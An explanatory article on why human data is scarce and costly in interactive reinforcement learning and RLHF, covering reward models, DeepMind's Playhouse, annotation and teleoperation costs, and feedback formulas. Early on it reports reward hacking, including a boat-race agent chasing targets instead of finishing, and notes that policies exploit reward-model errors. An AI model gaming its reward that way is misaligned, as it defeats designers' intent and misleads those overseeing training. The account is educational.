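# The scarcity of human data in interactive reinforcement learning: collection costs, types of feedback and evaluation

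## What is interactive reinforcement learning, and what do people contribute to it?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts learns to behave in ways that score well. In interactive reinforcement learning, people take part in the training by playing alongside the program, showing it what to do, correcting it, or supplying the score themselves. Researchers have applied it to simulated characters, physical robots, game partners and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots. Every application needs some data from people, who produce it slowly and often disagree about it.

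### Rewards, and tasks that lack one

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, step by step. The situation at a given moment is the *state*. Often the agent has access to only part of the state, such as a camera image, and that part is its *observation*. After each *action*, the state changes, partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, nowadays usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one stretch of behaviour, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

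Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over trajectories, because one policy can produce many different trajectories by chance.

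For a simple task, the reward function can fit on one line. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the example of an agent crossing a grid, which gets −1 for every step and +1 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, a five-step route totals −4 and a nine-step route −8, so the agent learns to prefer short routes without anyone telling it what a short route looks like.

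*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of asking a household robot to set a cup down near you to show how hard it can be to program a reward function. The function would have to cover every way of wording the request and every acceptable way of fulfilling it, regardless of the cup's colour. It would also need a definition of "near", and a fixed distance isn't enough, since a cup on the floor behind your chair is close by but no use to you. Even "lift the object" is awkward to program, because someone has to decide how high counts as lifted and how far that height depends on the object, as DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team point out in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022).

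A rough approximation can be worse than it looks, because the agent optimises the reward the programmer wrote, not the one they intended. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi retell the case of an agent in a boat race that hit special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish, because the targets earned more reward. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets a high score through behaviour the designer didn't want.

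### Partner, teacher, judge

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and picks a learning algorithm, and the agent then learns without further human input. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi define interactive reinforcement learning as a setting in which a person in the loop adjusts some part of the algorithm, such as the reward, the policy or the way the agent explores, to improve it or fit it to a task. The better-known term *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is narrower. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the sub-field in which human feedback defines the agent's goal.

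People have three roles in interactive reinforcement learning. A *partner* acts alongside the agent, for example as the other player in a game or the customer in a conversation. A *teacher* supplies what the agent learns from. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) sorts the teaching of robots into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, and a *comparison* is a ranking of two pieces of behaviour. A *judge* measures how good the trained agent is. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) places teaching and judging in separate phases of a project. Experts advise and correct the agent while it learns, and domain experts later decide whether it is ready for use or needs more work.

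A *participant* interacts live with an agent, while an *annotator* judges recorded behaviour or written output without taking part. Partners are always participants, but teachers and judges can be either.

These roles matter for scarcity because an hour of someone's time seldom covers more than one of them. If a participant talks to an agent for an hour, the recording shows what the agent did but not which replies were good, so an annotator has to review it. The annotator judges the replies but adds no new conversation. Neither person tests the trained agent, because it did not exist yet.

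### From key presses to reward models

Early systems fed people's approval to the agent more or less directly. Cobot, a software agent in an online text world, took its rewards from many users at once. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, which was designed for people without technical training. A single trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent uses the key presses to fit a model of how the trainer will respond to each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, it does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences before pressing the key.

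Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, using their approval as feedback. After two practice runs per trainer, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The strongest automatic methods of the time needed thousands of games to reach their peak, but then cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

Live approval also runs into trouble when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice, since nobody is going to watch all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this with a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human feedback to score behaviour in place of a person. Three processes run side by side:

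1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better.
3. The reward model is itself retrained to fit all the comparisons so far.

This loop of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and training the policy is still the core of the field. The person sees less than 1% of what the agent does. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, and contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody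 had a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The researchers, who knew the system well, made those comparisons themselves.

The agent needs feedback throughout training. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, using computer-generated answers in place of human ones. The agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early play and captured only part of the goal. It lacked *on-policy data*, which is data about the current agent's behaviour rather than that of an earlier version or another agent.

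The same method was then applied to language models, most visibly in OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the pipeline. First, people write examples of good replies, and the model learns to imitate them. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's own replies, which is usually much easier than writing an ideal one, and a reward model learns from their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to increase the predicted reward. It includes a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained model, because this training tends to produce replies that the reward model overrates. The prompt is the state and the whole reply counts as one action, so many versions of the method involve no sequence of steps, which makes them much simpler than controlling a robot in a kitchen.

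### What checkable rewards leave to people

Since then, a large part of language-model training has moved to rewards that need no annotator. If a maths problem has a known answer or a piece of code has tests, a program can score the attempt instantly and at almost no cost. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, partly because a learned reward model is an approximation with errors the policy can exploit.

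Developers now combine the two. They first trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, using only rule-based checks, such as matching answers and running code. A later stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. The helpfulness reward model was meant to capture human preferences, but its developers generated the 66,000 preference pairs by prompting another language model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

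The two kinds of reward are still poorly integrated. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes two largely disconnected tracks, one for maths and code and one for open-ended tasks. Attempts to use program-checked rewards for open-ended writing show how little of it a program can assess. The mixed reward in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a component that runs as code and checks things like length, keywords, formatting and counts, while the other components assess the quality of the text.

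Liu and colleagues list helpfulness, safety, tone and style among the qualities that checkable rewards do not directly capture, and they regard such rewards as a complement to human feedback. These rewards also do not directly capture most of what happens between an agent and a person who is present. For example, a test suite cannot determine whether a cup is close enough to the person or whether the agent was a good game partner.

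### The Playhouse

DeepMind's Playhouse involves nearly all of these difficulties, and its builders recorded in unusual detail what they asked people to do. The company's Interactive Agents Group introduced it in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) as the Playroom, a simulated L-shaped room full of toys and household objects, and expanded it into a house with several rooms in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). Two players each control a virtual robot that can move, look around, grab things and type messages. The *setter* explores and then gives an instruction or asks a question, and the *solver* carries out the instruction or answers. To keep the games varied, the setter often gets a loose prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you something", and improvises a request from it.

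One recorded game shows why nobody could program a reward for this. A setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. A blue keyboard was also next to the table, and the solver lifted that instead. The researchers counted this as a success because the keyboard fit the instruction, but a script that checked for the aeroplane would have scored it as a failure.

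Abramson and colleagues wrote scripted rewards for six simple skills, such as lifting and counting, and trained agents on them as a comparison. Those agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly on requests taken from real interactions with people. This is one of the field's most direct tests of programmed rewards as an alternative to human feedback, though it covers only six scripts in one simulated house.

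Training an agent from scratch with human feedback wasn't practical either. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calculates that if an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person must watch about a thousand trials before there is a success to reward. So the team began with imitation. For the 2021 agent, pairs of people played 2.94 years' worth of five-minute episodes. That is nearly 26,000 hours of play, and twice as many person-hours because each episode needs two players. The team then trained a network to reproduce the solvers' actions.

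The 2022 work added human feedback to imitation learning. Human setters played with the imitation-trained agent as solver, so that the recordings included its own mistakes. Annotators later watched episodes and marked the moments when the solver moved towards or away from the goal, making about 14 marks per episode and 5.1 million in all. A reward model learned from these marks, and the agent then trained against that model in replays of old episodes. The replays took no further human time, but a replayed setter can't answer a clarifying question. Finally, new participants played live with the trained agent and said after each instruction whether it had succeeded, giving about 3.5 verdicts in five minutes. The agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human solvers' success rate.

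The team ran the loop twice for one task, building a tower. The first round required 55,000 new episodes of people playing with the agent. The second required another 66,000 and new annotations, because a reward model is useful only for judging behaviour close to what its annotators have seen. After the second round, the agent scored better than people at building towers.

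## Why does data from people cost so much?

The Playhouse team had to bring people back for a second round of play with its tower-building agent, because the first recordings no longer covered what the agent did. Each episode costs money, and so does having to start again. A simple equation puts the two together:

$$C = K \times N \times (t\,w + c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of usable items, such as comparisons, demonstrations or whole conversations. Each item takes $t$ hours of human time, counting everyone involved, at an hourly wage of $w$. $c$ is the item's share of the cost of recruitment, training, checking and equipment, and $K$ is the number of times the team has to collect the data. If the team throws away half of what people produce, the time per usable item doubles.

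When the time per item, $t$, is small, even hundreds of items cost little. Christiano and colleagues trained one of their simulated robots with 700 comparisons. At a few seconds each, these amount to less than an hour of work, but live interaction is far slower.

### Five minutes of play take five minutes

A simulator can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, each faster than real time. Nobody can do that with a person, so every minute of interaction takes at least a minute of someone's time. Hiring more people gets the data sooner but doesn't reduce the total hours needed.

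The Playhouse team's feedback marks cover 364,690 five-minute episodes, which add up to about 30,400 hours of play, or nearly three and a half years without a break. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an average of 1.2 annotators per episode. Annotation would add another 36,500 hours if each of them watched the whole recording at normal speed, but the real figure may be lower because they could skip around in the video.

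At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, with one paid player per episode, the playing would cost about $456,000 and the watching about $547,000. These figures exclude recruitment, training, software and the second player in some of the episodes. In one set-up, a second person watched the agent, took over its body when it was failing, and then handed control back.

People also spend much of a session on things other than the behaviour the agent is supposed to learn. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes the earlier Playroom collection, in which an episode lasted 55 seconds on average. The setter spent 26 seconds looking around and thinking up a request, and the solver took 28 seconds to carry it out. Since both people were there throughout, 110 seconds of human time produced 28 seconds of demonstration. But the setters' time made the data more varied. The 610,608 episodes contain 320,144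 different setter messages, more than any programmer would want to write by hand.

### When the agent almost never succeeds

The team began with imitation because an untrained agent might succeed, on average, once in a thousand attempts. At five minutes an attempt, a thousand attempts take 83 hours, and the chance that none of them succeeds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. More than one trainer in three would therefore spend 83 hours without seeing a success to reward.

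*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* makes the point with information theory. A verdict of success or failure can't tell the agent more than the verdict's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A verdict on an agent that succeeds half the time carries 1 bit of information. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a verdict carries only 0.011 bits, so it takes about 88 such verdicts to provide as much information as one on the first agent. Feedback on a very good agent is expensive for the same reason. At the 89% success rate that the Playhouse agent reached, a verdict carries at most half a bit, and at 99% it carries 0.08 bits.

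A trainer could instead say which of two failures was less bad. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* accepts that this gives the agent some direction, but expects that the agent would show no visible improvement for a long time at first and that people would have to judge many more episodes. I think that depends on the task.

Christiano and colleagues could train a robot to backflip using only human comparisons because people could tell from a second or two of video which attempt was closer to a flip. Ranking two failed five-minute attempts to tidy a room is much harder.

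There is a second obstacle, which a result called the *performance difference lemma* describes:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_s \pi^*(s)\sum_a \big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The left side is the gap in expected total reward between an expert, $\pi^*$, and the agent, $\pi$. On the right, $\pi^*(s)$ is how often the expert visits state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ there and then acting as the agent would. The outer sum gives more weight to states the expert visits often. An expert asked to bring a cup spends much of the time holding it, but an agent that never picks up the cup gets no feedback on where to put it.

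Training the agent to imitate human demonstrations gets it to states where human evaluations of its behavior are worth collecting. This still takes human time, because someone has to record the demonstrations.

### The market for expert feedback

A Playhouse annotator only has to recognise objects such as a cup, but language-model developers increasingly need lawyers, doctors and other professionals who can tell whether the advice in a reply is right. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits these professionals as contractors and sells their work to AI developers.

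The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. That would be about $410 million in six months. A developer therefore pays around $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a contractor, and the difference covers Mercor's other costs and any profit.

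Expert pay is harder to estimate. Some experts make $1,000 an hour, according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The article reports that Mercor was paying around 30,000 people in February. Split evenly among them, $410 million is about $13,700 each, or less than 14 hours' work at $1,000 an hour. So either that rate is rare or most contractors work very little. The workforce may also have grown since February. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) gives a figure of more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but Foody runs the company, and $410 million split among five million people is $82 each.

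Besides comparing replies, some of these experts write *rubrics*, which are scoring guides that developers use to train and test models. One rubric can be used to score many replies, so an hour spent writing it produces more feedback than an hour of comparisons.

Mercor's growth is some evidence that checkable rewards haven't ended the demand for human judgement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Mercor's revenue includes evaluation as well as training data, and the company may have taken business from competitors.

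### Robots need an operator, a machine and a lot of deleted recordings

Most robot demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person moves a set of controls and the robot copies the movement while a computer records its joint movements and camera footage. The recordings suit the robot because the robot itself made the movements. But every session occupies a robot and a person, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) says that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

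Fernando Flores, an operator at the San Francisco startup Encord, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. After each attempt, Flores pours the coffee back into the pot by hand and deletes the recording if the robot spilled any. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of data, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*.

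How much usable data an hour of work yields varies enormously:

- *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, because teleoperation kept two people busy. One person filming their own hands produced about 45 minutes.
- In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a demonstration took about 48 seconds including resetting the scene, so 150 of them took two hours.
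- *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) had one operator steer a simulated robot in virtual reality. In 35 minutes, 10 of 230 attempts met the standard, which amounts to less than a minute of accepted data.

The strict standard in the virtual-reality experiment may not have been necessary. The researchers also collected partial demonstrations that never reached the goal, which took fewer attempts and less time. Robots retrained with either set succeeded in 83–100% of evaluations on average. The experiment had only one operator, so it is only limited evidence that some teams hold demonstrations to a higher standard than they need.

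Better controls also speed up collection. *DexDirect* (2026) gave ten participants the same amount of time with each of three interfaces. They recorded 481 successful demonstrations when they guided the robot's arm directly, compared with 151 and 28 with two teleoperation systems. On the slowest system, nobody successfully demonstrated wiping a whiteboard or typing on a keyboard.

Operators also differ in skill. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compared better and worse operators on two simulated tasks. On one task, most of the difference came from policies that finished after a 25-second limit, and it shrank when the limit was longer. On the other, most of the difference remained even with a longer limit. The study also calculates a break-even pay ratio, which is how little a weaker operator must be paid, relative to a better one, for the data to be worth buying. Mixing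 the two groups' data can reduce performance further, so hiring weaker operators at lower pay may not save money.

*PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates that labour in North America costs about $290 per usable hour of data, excluding the robot and venue, with a range of $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions. In China, its researchers got a quote of 800 yuan ($117) per hour for the full service. They are proposing a cheaper, automated alternative, so a high estimate for human labour helps their case.

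The Chinese price may not even cover the cost. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, an unsigned newsletter from July 2026, uses figures from AgiBot, a robot maker with a large data factory. A typical recording there lasts 10.7 seconds. When a reporter visited, one busy station made about 200 recordings in a day, but the factory's running total implies a much lower average per robot. Operators earn 21 to 26 yuan an hour, and the newsletter spreads a robot's 308,100-yuan price over three years.

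| | Busy station | Factory average |
|---|---|---|
| Usable data per robot per day | 36 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Labour per usable hour | 265–416 yuan | 1,431–2,244 yuan |
| Robot per usable hour | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
| Total | 740–890 yuan | 3,990–4,800 yuan |

Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan. In both columns, the robot costs more than its operator because it depreciates every day, even when no one is recording.

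The factory average is probably too low to represent the whole industry. A Beijing facility with over 150 robots has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside clients, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026). Collecting that much data would have taken about five years at 6.6 minutes per robot per day, or 11 months at the busy station's rate. This comparison is rough because the facility also has more than 100 recording devices that don't need a robot.

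Filming people's hands removes the need for a robot, but it saves less than the low wages suggest. Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in China, films her chores for 20 yuan ($3) an hour, according to a Rest of World report republished by Scroll.in. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who put the cost of capturing such footage at about 100 yuan an hour and of preparing it for training at 500 to 700. If those figures are typical, Gao's wage is about 3% of the total. Contracts can also give one buyer exclusive rights to the footage, so the seller can't spread the cost over several customers. Video also doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping.

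### Pay, consent and working conditions

A team can spend less on data by paying workers less, but this shifts part of the cost to them. Some robot companies already employ operators in Mexico and the Philippines, and Encord's co-founder expects to move some remote operation to cheaper places. Flores told the reporter that the repetition also causes some discomfort, but breaks or a change of task would reduce the number of recordings in a shift.

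Mercor's contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives, so outsiders can't easily check their pay and conditions. The company screens applicants with AI-run video interviews, which presumably saves it money on recruitment, though applicants still give up their time.

Getting consent takes time as well. Researchers have to explain what they will record and how they will use it, and a university study usually needs approval from an ethics committee before the first session. Filming in a home may capture relatives who haven't agreed to be recorded. Consent can also limit reuse. Someone who agreed to play a five-minute game for one study hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company train agents on the recording for years.

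### Why old feedback loses value

Feedback on an agent can go out of date because the agent changes, whereas the label "cat" on a photograph of a cat stays correct. A team may therefore have to collect feedback more than once, and $K$ is the number of times it has to do so.

Data from people costs so much partly because an improving agent keeps moving away from the behaviour on which the reward model can be trusted. The Playhouse team widened the reward model's coverage a little without more annotators. In about a third of cases, they replaced the setter's instruction or the solver's reply with one from another episode, which almost always produced an example of wrong behaviour. These examples taught the reward model to notice mismatches, but this method can't produce mistakes that no agent has made yet.

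The feedback itself can also depend on how skilled the agent is. Researchers call this *policy-dependent feedback*. A trainer may praise a beginner for something that would be disappointing from an expert. One way to write this down is with the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose fetching a cup is worth 1, and carrying it into the right room but leaving it out of reach is worth 0.4. For a beginner whose attempts average 0.1, leaving the cup out of reach has an advantage of +0.3, so the trainer approves. For a skilled agent that averages 0.9, the same behaviour has an advantage of −0.5, so the trainer disapproves. A reward model that treats both reactions as scores on one fixed scale will learn that the behaviour is roughly neutral, which is wrong for both agents.

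How reliable feedback remains as the agent changes depends partly on what annotators were asked. Answers to "Did the agent do what the setter asked?" should stay fairly reliable, because they don't depend on what the agent usually manages. The Playhouse marks should also stay reasonably reliable, since annotators judged progress towards a stated goal. Feedback from "good" and "bad" buttons with no further instructions is more likely to become outdated.

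### Replaying a recorded person

Teams would like to reuse recordings instead of calling people back for every training run. The Playhouse team thought that reinforcement learning with live participants would be difficult, because most existing algorithms needed too much data and weren't stable enough. It mainly used a method called *setter-replay*:

1. The system picks a recorded episode and rebuilds the house exactly as it was at the start.
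2. The recorded setter moves and types as before, step by step.
3. The agent plays the solver and can do whatever it likes.
4. The reward model scores the result, and the agent learns from the score.

An agent can make any number of attempts from one recording. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, imitation learning stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning with setter-replay roughly doubled the success rate. The predicted reward rose by a similar amount on episodes kept out of training, so the agent wasn't just memorising recordings.

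The method works best when the setter gives one clear instruction and then waits. The setter's recorded behaviour makes less sense the more the new agent differs from the original solver. Suppose the original solver picked up a blue mug and the setter typed "no, the red one". A better agent picks up the red mug straight away, but the replayed setter still corrects it. Timing is also a problem, because the original setters watched the solver to decide when to give the next instruction. In a replay, a slower agent gets interrupted and a faster one has to wait.

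### Reweighting old interactions

*Importance weighting* reuses recordings without making people react to things that didn't happen. Suppose a team has $n$ recordings of people interacting with an old policy, $\mu$, and wants to know how well a new policy, $\pi$, would do. It gives each recording a weight and averages the weighted rewards:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V}^{\pi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i$$

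$R_i$ is the total reward in recording $i$, and $T$ is the number of steps. If the new policy would make the recorded choices twice as often as the old one, the recording counts double. The person's behaviour doesn't appear in the weight, because a person who has seen the same events will respond in the same way whichever policy caused them. The estimate is correct on average, as long as the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take.

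An estimate that is right on average can still have enormous variance. For example, an agent might choose between actions A and B at each step, with the old policy choosing each half the time and the new one choosing A 90% of the time. Each A multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each B by 0.2. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is 1.64 after one step and is multiplied by 1.64 again with each further step. Dividing the number of recordings by the average squared weight gives a rough idea of how many recordings from the new policy they are worth.

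| Steps | Average squared weight | What 1,000 old recordings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 610 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 84 |
| 10 | 141 | 7 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.05 |

In the ten-step case, the new policy chooses A ten times in a row about 35% of the time, while the old one did so once in 1,024 attempts. A thousand recordings of the old policy will therefore contain about one such run, and quite possibly none. If there is one, it gets a weight of 357 and is the only evidence for more than a third of the new policy's behaviour.

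Playhouse agents choose 15 actions a second, so they take 20 steps in 1.3 seconds. Over a five-minute episode of 4,500 steps, the average squared weight would be about $10^{19}$ even if the new policy chose A only 55% of the time. Real policies agree on many steps, such as those where both do nothing, but small differences still compound over thousands of choices.

Capping the largest weights reduces the variance but biases the estimate. The method is much more useful for single decisions, such as which of two prepared replies to show a customer. With human demonstrations, the team also has to estimate $\mu$, because nobody knows how likely a person was to turn left instead of right. If the new agent does something the old one never did, weighting can't help. The recordings don't show how a person would react, so the team needs another session with a person to find out.

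## What kinds of feedback can people give, and how does each become a training signal?

People can give feedback through button presses, joystick recordings, sentences or pushes on a robot's arm, but an agent can't learn from any of these until something turns them into a reward. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call this step translation. They surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, such as whether the person judges one piece of behaviour or compares several, whether they saw that behaviour or imagined it, and whether they meant to give feedback at all. A button press needs almost no translation, but a frown needs a second trained model to guess whether it meant disapproval.

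### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula that covers most types of feedback. They treat the person as choosing an option $c$ from a set of options $C$. Each option stands for some behaviour, $\psi(c)$, and that behaviour has a reward $r$ in the person's mind. The probability of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

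The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ measures how reliably the person's choices follow the reward they have in mind. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the best option. The learner uses the person's choice to infer which rewards would make that choice likely.

With two segments, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, as the only options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1))$ gives

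$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)]\big)} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)]\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the *Bradley-Terry model* from 1952, which most reward models trained on comparisons still use.

Suppose the two segments have rewards of 2 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the person picks the better one 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 3$ they pick it 95% of the time. The reward model trains on the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. At $\beta = 1$ the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the better segment and 1.31 if they picked the worse one, so a surprising answer changes the model more.

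The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, multiplied by $\beta$. Rewards of 12 and 11 would produce the same answers as 2 and 1, and a 73% preference could come from a gap of 1 with a $\beta$ of 1 or a gap of a third with a $\beta$ of 3. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the zero point or the scale of the reward. Developers usually set $\beta$ to 1 and let training determine the scale.

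The formula also requires the set of options the person could choose from, which the learner often has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose a participant demonstrates the segment worth 1 because the joystick can't produce the one worth 2. The learner initially assigns equal probability to the true rewards and to the same rewards swapped. If it assumes that the participant could have produced either segment, it raises the probability of the swapped rewards to 73% at $\beta = 1$, and to 95% at $\beta = 3$, which assumes a more reliable participant. The probability should have stayed at 50%, since a choice with only one option reveals nothing about the rewards. Even at $\beta = 1$, three such demonstrations raise it to 95%.

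Changing the options, and the behaviour they stand for, produces the other types of feedback:

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two segments on the screen | The segment itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
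| Stop | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Standing still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Approval or disapproval | Two buttons | What the agent did, or what the person had expected |
| Instruction | Everything the person might have said | An average over all the behaviour that fits the words |

### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

To give a *rating*, a person watches a segment and scores it, say from 1 to 10. The reward model then learns to make its rewards for the individual steps add up to that score. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use the squared error for this:

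$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(v_i - \sum_{s \in \xi_i} \hat{r}(s)\Big)^2$$

Here $v_i$ is the person's score for segment $i$ and $\hat r$ is the reward model. If one person gives a segment 7 and another gives it 3, the model's best prediction is 5, which matches neither score. People also differ in how they use a scale, and their use of it changes between the start and end of a session.

Approve and disapprove buttons often produce policy-dependent feedback rather than a two-point rating, because people judge an agent against what they expect of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat each button press as a choice between what the agent did and what the person expected. In the earlier example, an agent carries a cup into the right room but leaves it out of reach, which is worth 0.4. At $\beta = 5$, a trainer who expected 0.1 approves 82% of the time, and one who expected 0.9 approves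 8% of the time. This method accounts for the trainer's expectations if the learner can estimate them, but the learner usually has no record of them.

Comparisons don't need a shared scale. The annotator watches two segments and picks one, and the Bradley-Terry model converts these choices into reward estimates. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show which moment in the segment determined the choice. Jeon and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. If both routes reach the goal and only one crosses the rug, the comparison shows that crossing the rug is bad but not whether reaching the goal is good.

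Pairs that are close in quality also cause problems. Many interfaces let annotators answer "equal" or "can't compare", and the team then counts the pair as half a preference for each option or discards it. Metz and colleagues generated all their feedback by computer from a known reward and left out pairs with nearly equal rewards. Human annotators don't have close pairs removed for them, so their comparisons will be noisier.

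The formula treats a *ranking* as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best item, then the best of what remains, and so on. For three items with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a $\beta$ of 1, the probability that the person ranks them all correctly is 49%. Developers often split a ranking into pairs instead, so that a ranking of four replies becomes six comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because each reply appears in three of them and misreading it affects all three.

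### Demonstrations and corrections

A demonstration is a choice among every trajectory the person could have produced:

$$P(\xi_D \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_D)\big)}{\sum_{\xi} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi)\big)}$$

A demonstration contains more information than one comparison. In the rug example, the possible trajectories include some that never reach the goal, so a demonstration shows both that the goal is worth reaching and that the rug is worth avoiding.

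The sum in the denominator is hard to compute. With five possible actions per step, there are almost ten million possible sequences of ten actions, and real tasks have far more. Researchers either estimate the sum from a sample or avoid it. Metz and colleagues pair each demonstration with a recording of random behaviour and train on the pair as if someone had preferred the demonstration. In their experiments, this worked better than pairing demonstrations with attempts by a half-trained agent.

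A team can also skip the reward and train the policy directly to copy the person, by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the recorded actions. The Playhouse team began this way. Copying is simple and stable, but the policy also copies the person's hesitations and mistakes, and it has no measure of success that would let it outperform the person. Learning a reward from the same recordings avoids some of these problems only if the learner realistically models what the person was able to do, as the joystick example shows.

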